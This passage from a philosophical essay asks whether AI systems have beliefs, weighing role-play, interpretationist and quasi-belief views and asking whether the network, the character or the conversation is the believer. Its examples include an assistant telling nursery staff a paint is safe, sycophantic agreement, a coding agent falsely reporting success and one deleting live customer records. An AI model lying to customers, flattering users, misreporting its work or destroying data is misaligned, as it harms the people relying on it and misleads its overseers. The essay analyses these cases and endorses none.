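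Shanahan and colleagues (2023) proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles. We can then predict what a chatbot will write from the beliefs and goals of its character, as we do with a character in a novel, without assuming that anyone really has them. They were cautious about what lies behind the role. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) considers the stronger claim that models only play roles and have no mental states of their own. He objects that role play normally needs an actor. When an improviser plays an angry man, we can explain the performance by her real intention to make him seem angry.

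One could reply that a performance can make sense even if nobody planned it. Shevlin compares early language models to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The comparison suits models that shifted between voices, but is less convincing for an assistant that keeps a stable character, looks things up and works with other agents. He concludes that we might reasonably ascribe belief-like states to such systems by degrees, along several dimensions, as Egan suggested for delusions. His objection is not decisive, because training might keep a character stable without giving the system any beliefs. But training can't have scripted the assistant's response to a web page written this morning, so something in the system must take in and use the new information.

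### One network with two answers

Suppose a nursery school and a paint shop use assistants that run on the same neural network. When the nursery's staff ask whether a certain paint is safe for a cot, their assistant always says no. The shop's assistant, which is instructed to sell the paint, always answers yes to the same question. None of the writers above discusses this case, but the table shows what their positions seem to imply.

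| Position | Picture of belief | What it implies about the paint |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | A description of the whole machine in sentences chosen by the describer | It believes the paint is unsafe only if every good description says so |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Inner representations that steadily guide action, whether as a list or a map | Either there are two agents with different beliefs, or one agent is lying |
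| Schwitzgebel | A region of dispositions | It is in between, unless the sales instructions excuse the "yes" |
| Posłajko | Useful and sometimes true descriptions, with no need for stored items | We can choose the description that works best for our purpose |
| Chalmers | Interpretationism, used only to define quasi-belief | One conversation quasi-believes that the paint is safe, another that it isn't |
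| Role play | Pretence | Two characters disagree, and there may be no believer behind them |

The sales instructions might excuse the model's false answer, just as stinginess excused Joe's silence about his beer. We could test this by looking at what else the model does in the shop. Suppose it also prepares deliveries, and replaces this paint with a different one whenever the customer is a nursery. It is then acting on the claim it denies to customers, which is good evidence that it believes*, or at least quasi-believes, that the paint is unsafe.

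Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, without pursuing it, the possibility that models are so unlike existing minds that no fact determines how our concepts apply to them. This would differ from the indeterminacy Crane finds in Sam. The word "believe" plainly applies to people, and Sam is a difficult case because his behaviour is so mixed. A model could be perfectly consistent and still be a difficult case, if our use of the word has never settled what to say about such a system.

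### Hunches, wishes and fantasies in a machine

The probabilities a model gives its answers are probabilities of words, although an answer given with low confidence looks like a hunch. Asked whether it will rain, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.7, and Ines also put the chance of rain at 0.3. But a model can be sure of an answer and still divide the probability among several phrasings. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so this one could say "yes" on three mornings out of ten even if nothing had changed.

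Ines's hunch leads her to take the umbrella every time, for a loss of 1. An agent that took one only when its answer came out as "yes" would carry it on 30 per cent of mornings. On the others it would face an average loss of 3, so its overall average loss would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. An agent that regularly says it isn't sure, checks the forecast, or takes small precautions is more like a person with a hunch.

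Flattering agreement resembles wishful thinking, because in both cases somebody's wishes affect what the model or person accepts. The main difference is that wishful thinkers are influenced by their own wishes. Mrs White wants her son to be innocent, and she would go on thinking he was even if nobody were listening. A sycophantic model adopts the opinion of whichever user it is talking to, so it would probably tell the prosecutor that her son was guilty. This is more like flattery, which doesn't require the flatterer to believe what they say.

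Real wishful thinking requires the system's own goal to distort its view of the facts. A coding agent comes closer to this when it is supposed to finish a program and decides too easily that the program works. But it may report success simply because its training rewarded such reports. It would help to know whether the agent also relies on the program in its later work, as Mrs White relied on her son's innocence when she hired a detective.

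An assigned character resembles a fantasy. A model told to play a sea captain can describe a storm it has never seen, just as the woman at the philosophy talk can imagine ruling Sweden. But she also has ordinary beliefs, and she can tell them apart from her daydream. It is less clear what a model returns to when it stops playing the captain, because its usual manner as a helpful assistant is also a character that its developers trained it to play.

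A character can also affect what happens outside the story. Shevlin describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It could do neither. But it was managing a real business, and it mixed fantasy with practical reasoning when it planned real deliveries around an imaginary body, so it is closer to Price's boy in the dark passage than to the daydreamer.

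### The network, the character or the conversation

Before deciding what an AI system believes, we need to know what counts as the system. The hardware is a poor candidate, because one computer can serve many conversations and successive replies in one conversation can come from different computers. Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which runs on computers around the world but is still one cart to the shopper. The same essay distinguishes virtual entities from fictional ones such as Frodo, because a chatbot responds to what its user has just written and Frodo can't answer his readers.

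Treating the network or each conversation as the believer affects whether beliefs look definite. Suppose people ask a model the same question in 1,000 conversations, and it firmly says yes in 700 and no in 300. If the network is the believer, it is in an in-between state. If each conversation is a believer, 700 believe the claim and 300 reject it, and each may have a definite list of beliefs.

This way of rescuing the list view is too easy if we can use it without limit. Whenever a model changes its answer halfway through a conversation, we could say that a new believer has replaced the old one. Every answer would eventually have its own believer, and knowing that believer's beliefs would not help us predict the next answer. Defenders of Lewis's fragments have the same difficulty.

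A conversation also seems too short-lived to have standing beliefs. A model can name the capital of France ten seconds into a conversation, but this ability comes from the network's weights. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights hold lasting representations, while the network's activity during a conversation holds something more like judgements. Helton holds that every belief must be revisable, and a critic could conclude that models have no beliefs because their weights don't change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein use their distinction to reply that a model can still take account of examples and corrections during a conversation. On Helton's view, a model might therefore have judgements that count as beliefs but no standing beliefs, which would be very odd by human standards.

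It is more natural to ascribe standing beliefs to the assistant character than to the network that produces it. The character has much the same manner and opinions across many conversations, and it needn't share the views of a villain whom the same network writes into a story. But it can be hard to say where one character ends and another begins. If the paint shop instructs the assistant to "help customers choose a paint", the nursery and the shop seem to have one assistant with two jobs. If the shop tells it "you are Rick, and you love this paint", the shop has a character of its own. Many real instructions assign a job and also partly define a character.

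### Lies and mistakes

A liar usually asserts something that she doesn't believe. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes, wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not reflect what we believe. If so, a system without beliefs can be neither honest nor dishonest. The paper replies that we could call its statements "quasi-assertions", and that people might learn from these just as they learn from assertions. By the same reasoning, we could speak of quasi-lies, which would mislead people as effectively as lies do.

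Honesty tests also depend on who holds the belief that a statement contradicts. The MASK benchmark compares a model's statements under pressure with its answer in a separate, neutral conversation. If each conversation is a different believer, a mismatch doesn't show that either one contradicted itself, though the neutral answer is some evidence of what both learnt in training. The method makes better sense if the believer is the network or the assistant character, because the same believer then gives both answers.

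Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to explain a model's unstable answers while still ascribing beliefs. Each session might be a new agent with its own beliefs, or one stable agent might have a goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. Suppose a model tells five users with conflicting opinions that each of them is right. We could ascribe five different beliefs to five agents, or one belief and a goal of pleasing people to a single agent. McCarthy's preference for economy favours the single agent, and this explanation also lets us predict that the model will tell a sixth user he is right. If the answers instead vary with accidents of wording, such as whether the question ends with "please", the goal doesn't explain them and we have no reason to say the model is lying.

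People also explain a machine's actions by what it took to be true. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that knows the pills are in a certain drawer. Somebody moves them while the robot is away, and when the pills are due it goes to the old drawer. We would naturally say it thought the pills were still there, especially if it then asks whether anybody has moved them.

Such an explanation may matter more when an agent does harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer records. It may have mistaken them for a test copy, known what they were and deleted them to save space, or tried to cancel the deletion and failed. The company would need to correct the agent's information in the first case, its goals in the second, and the cancel command in the third. McCarthy had to consider much the same possibilities when his house overheated.

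Engineers can run a program again under slightly different conditions, which nobody can do with a person. Suppose the agent deletes the records in 18 of 20 repeated sessions, but in only 1 of 20 after the engineers add a plain note saying that the records are live. This is good evidence that it had mistaken them for a copy. If it reads and repeats the note but still deletes them in 17 of 20 sessions, a false belief probably wasn't the reason. Both conclusions hold for quasi-beliefs too, so the company can act on them without knowing whether the agent has a mind.

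### How readily people see minds in AI

Many people already seem willing to ascribe consciousness to chatbots. Shevlin reports a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, who explained to participants what consciousness is and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave a likelihood above zero. In a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, with more than 3,000 participants in seventy countries, about a third said that they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Behaviour such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question impressed them most. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than others, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

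The figures are less striking than they first appear. If three people put the chance at 0, 1 and 2 per cent, two-thirds of them have answered above zero, although all three think ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious. Someone who once believed that a chatbot was conscious may have believed it only briefly. Both surveys also asked about consciousness rather than belief, and a person can think that a chatbot believes Paris is in France but feels nothing.

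Shevlin adds that people may talk about a chatbot's mind half in play, as they do about a character in a film, and that companies deliberately design chatbots to seem human. People's willingness to see a mind in a chatbot is therefore partly a result of its design. Under interpretationism, public opinion doesn't settle whether a chatbot has beliefs either, because people can eagerly ascribe beliefs without explaining any behaviour. Drivers often say that a car doesn't want to start, for example, but this doesn't help them predict when it will.

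Public usage could still change what the word "believe" means. Schwitzgebel expects people to find the asterisk in "belief*" awkward to pronounce and drop it, until it seems literally true that robots believe things. The word "fly" has changed in a similar way. Shevlin notes that we say aeroplanes fly, although we don't say submarines swim. If "believe" changes too, it will be correct English to say that the nursing robot believes the pills are in the drawer. But the robot will be no different, and a nurse who wants to know whether it will notice that the pills are gone will still have to test it.
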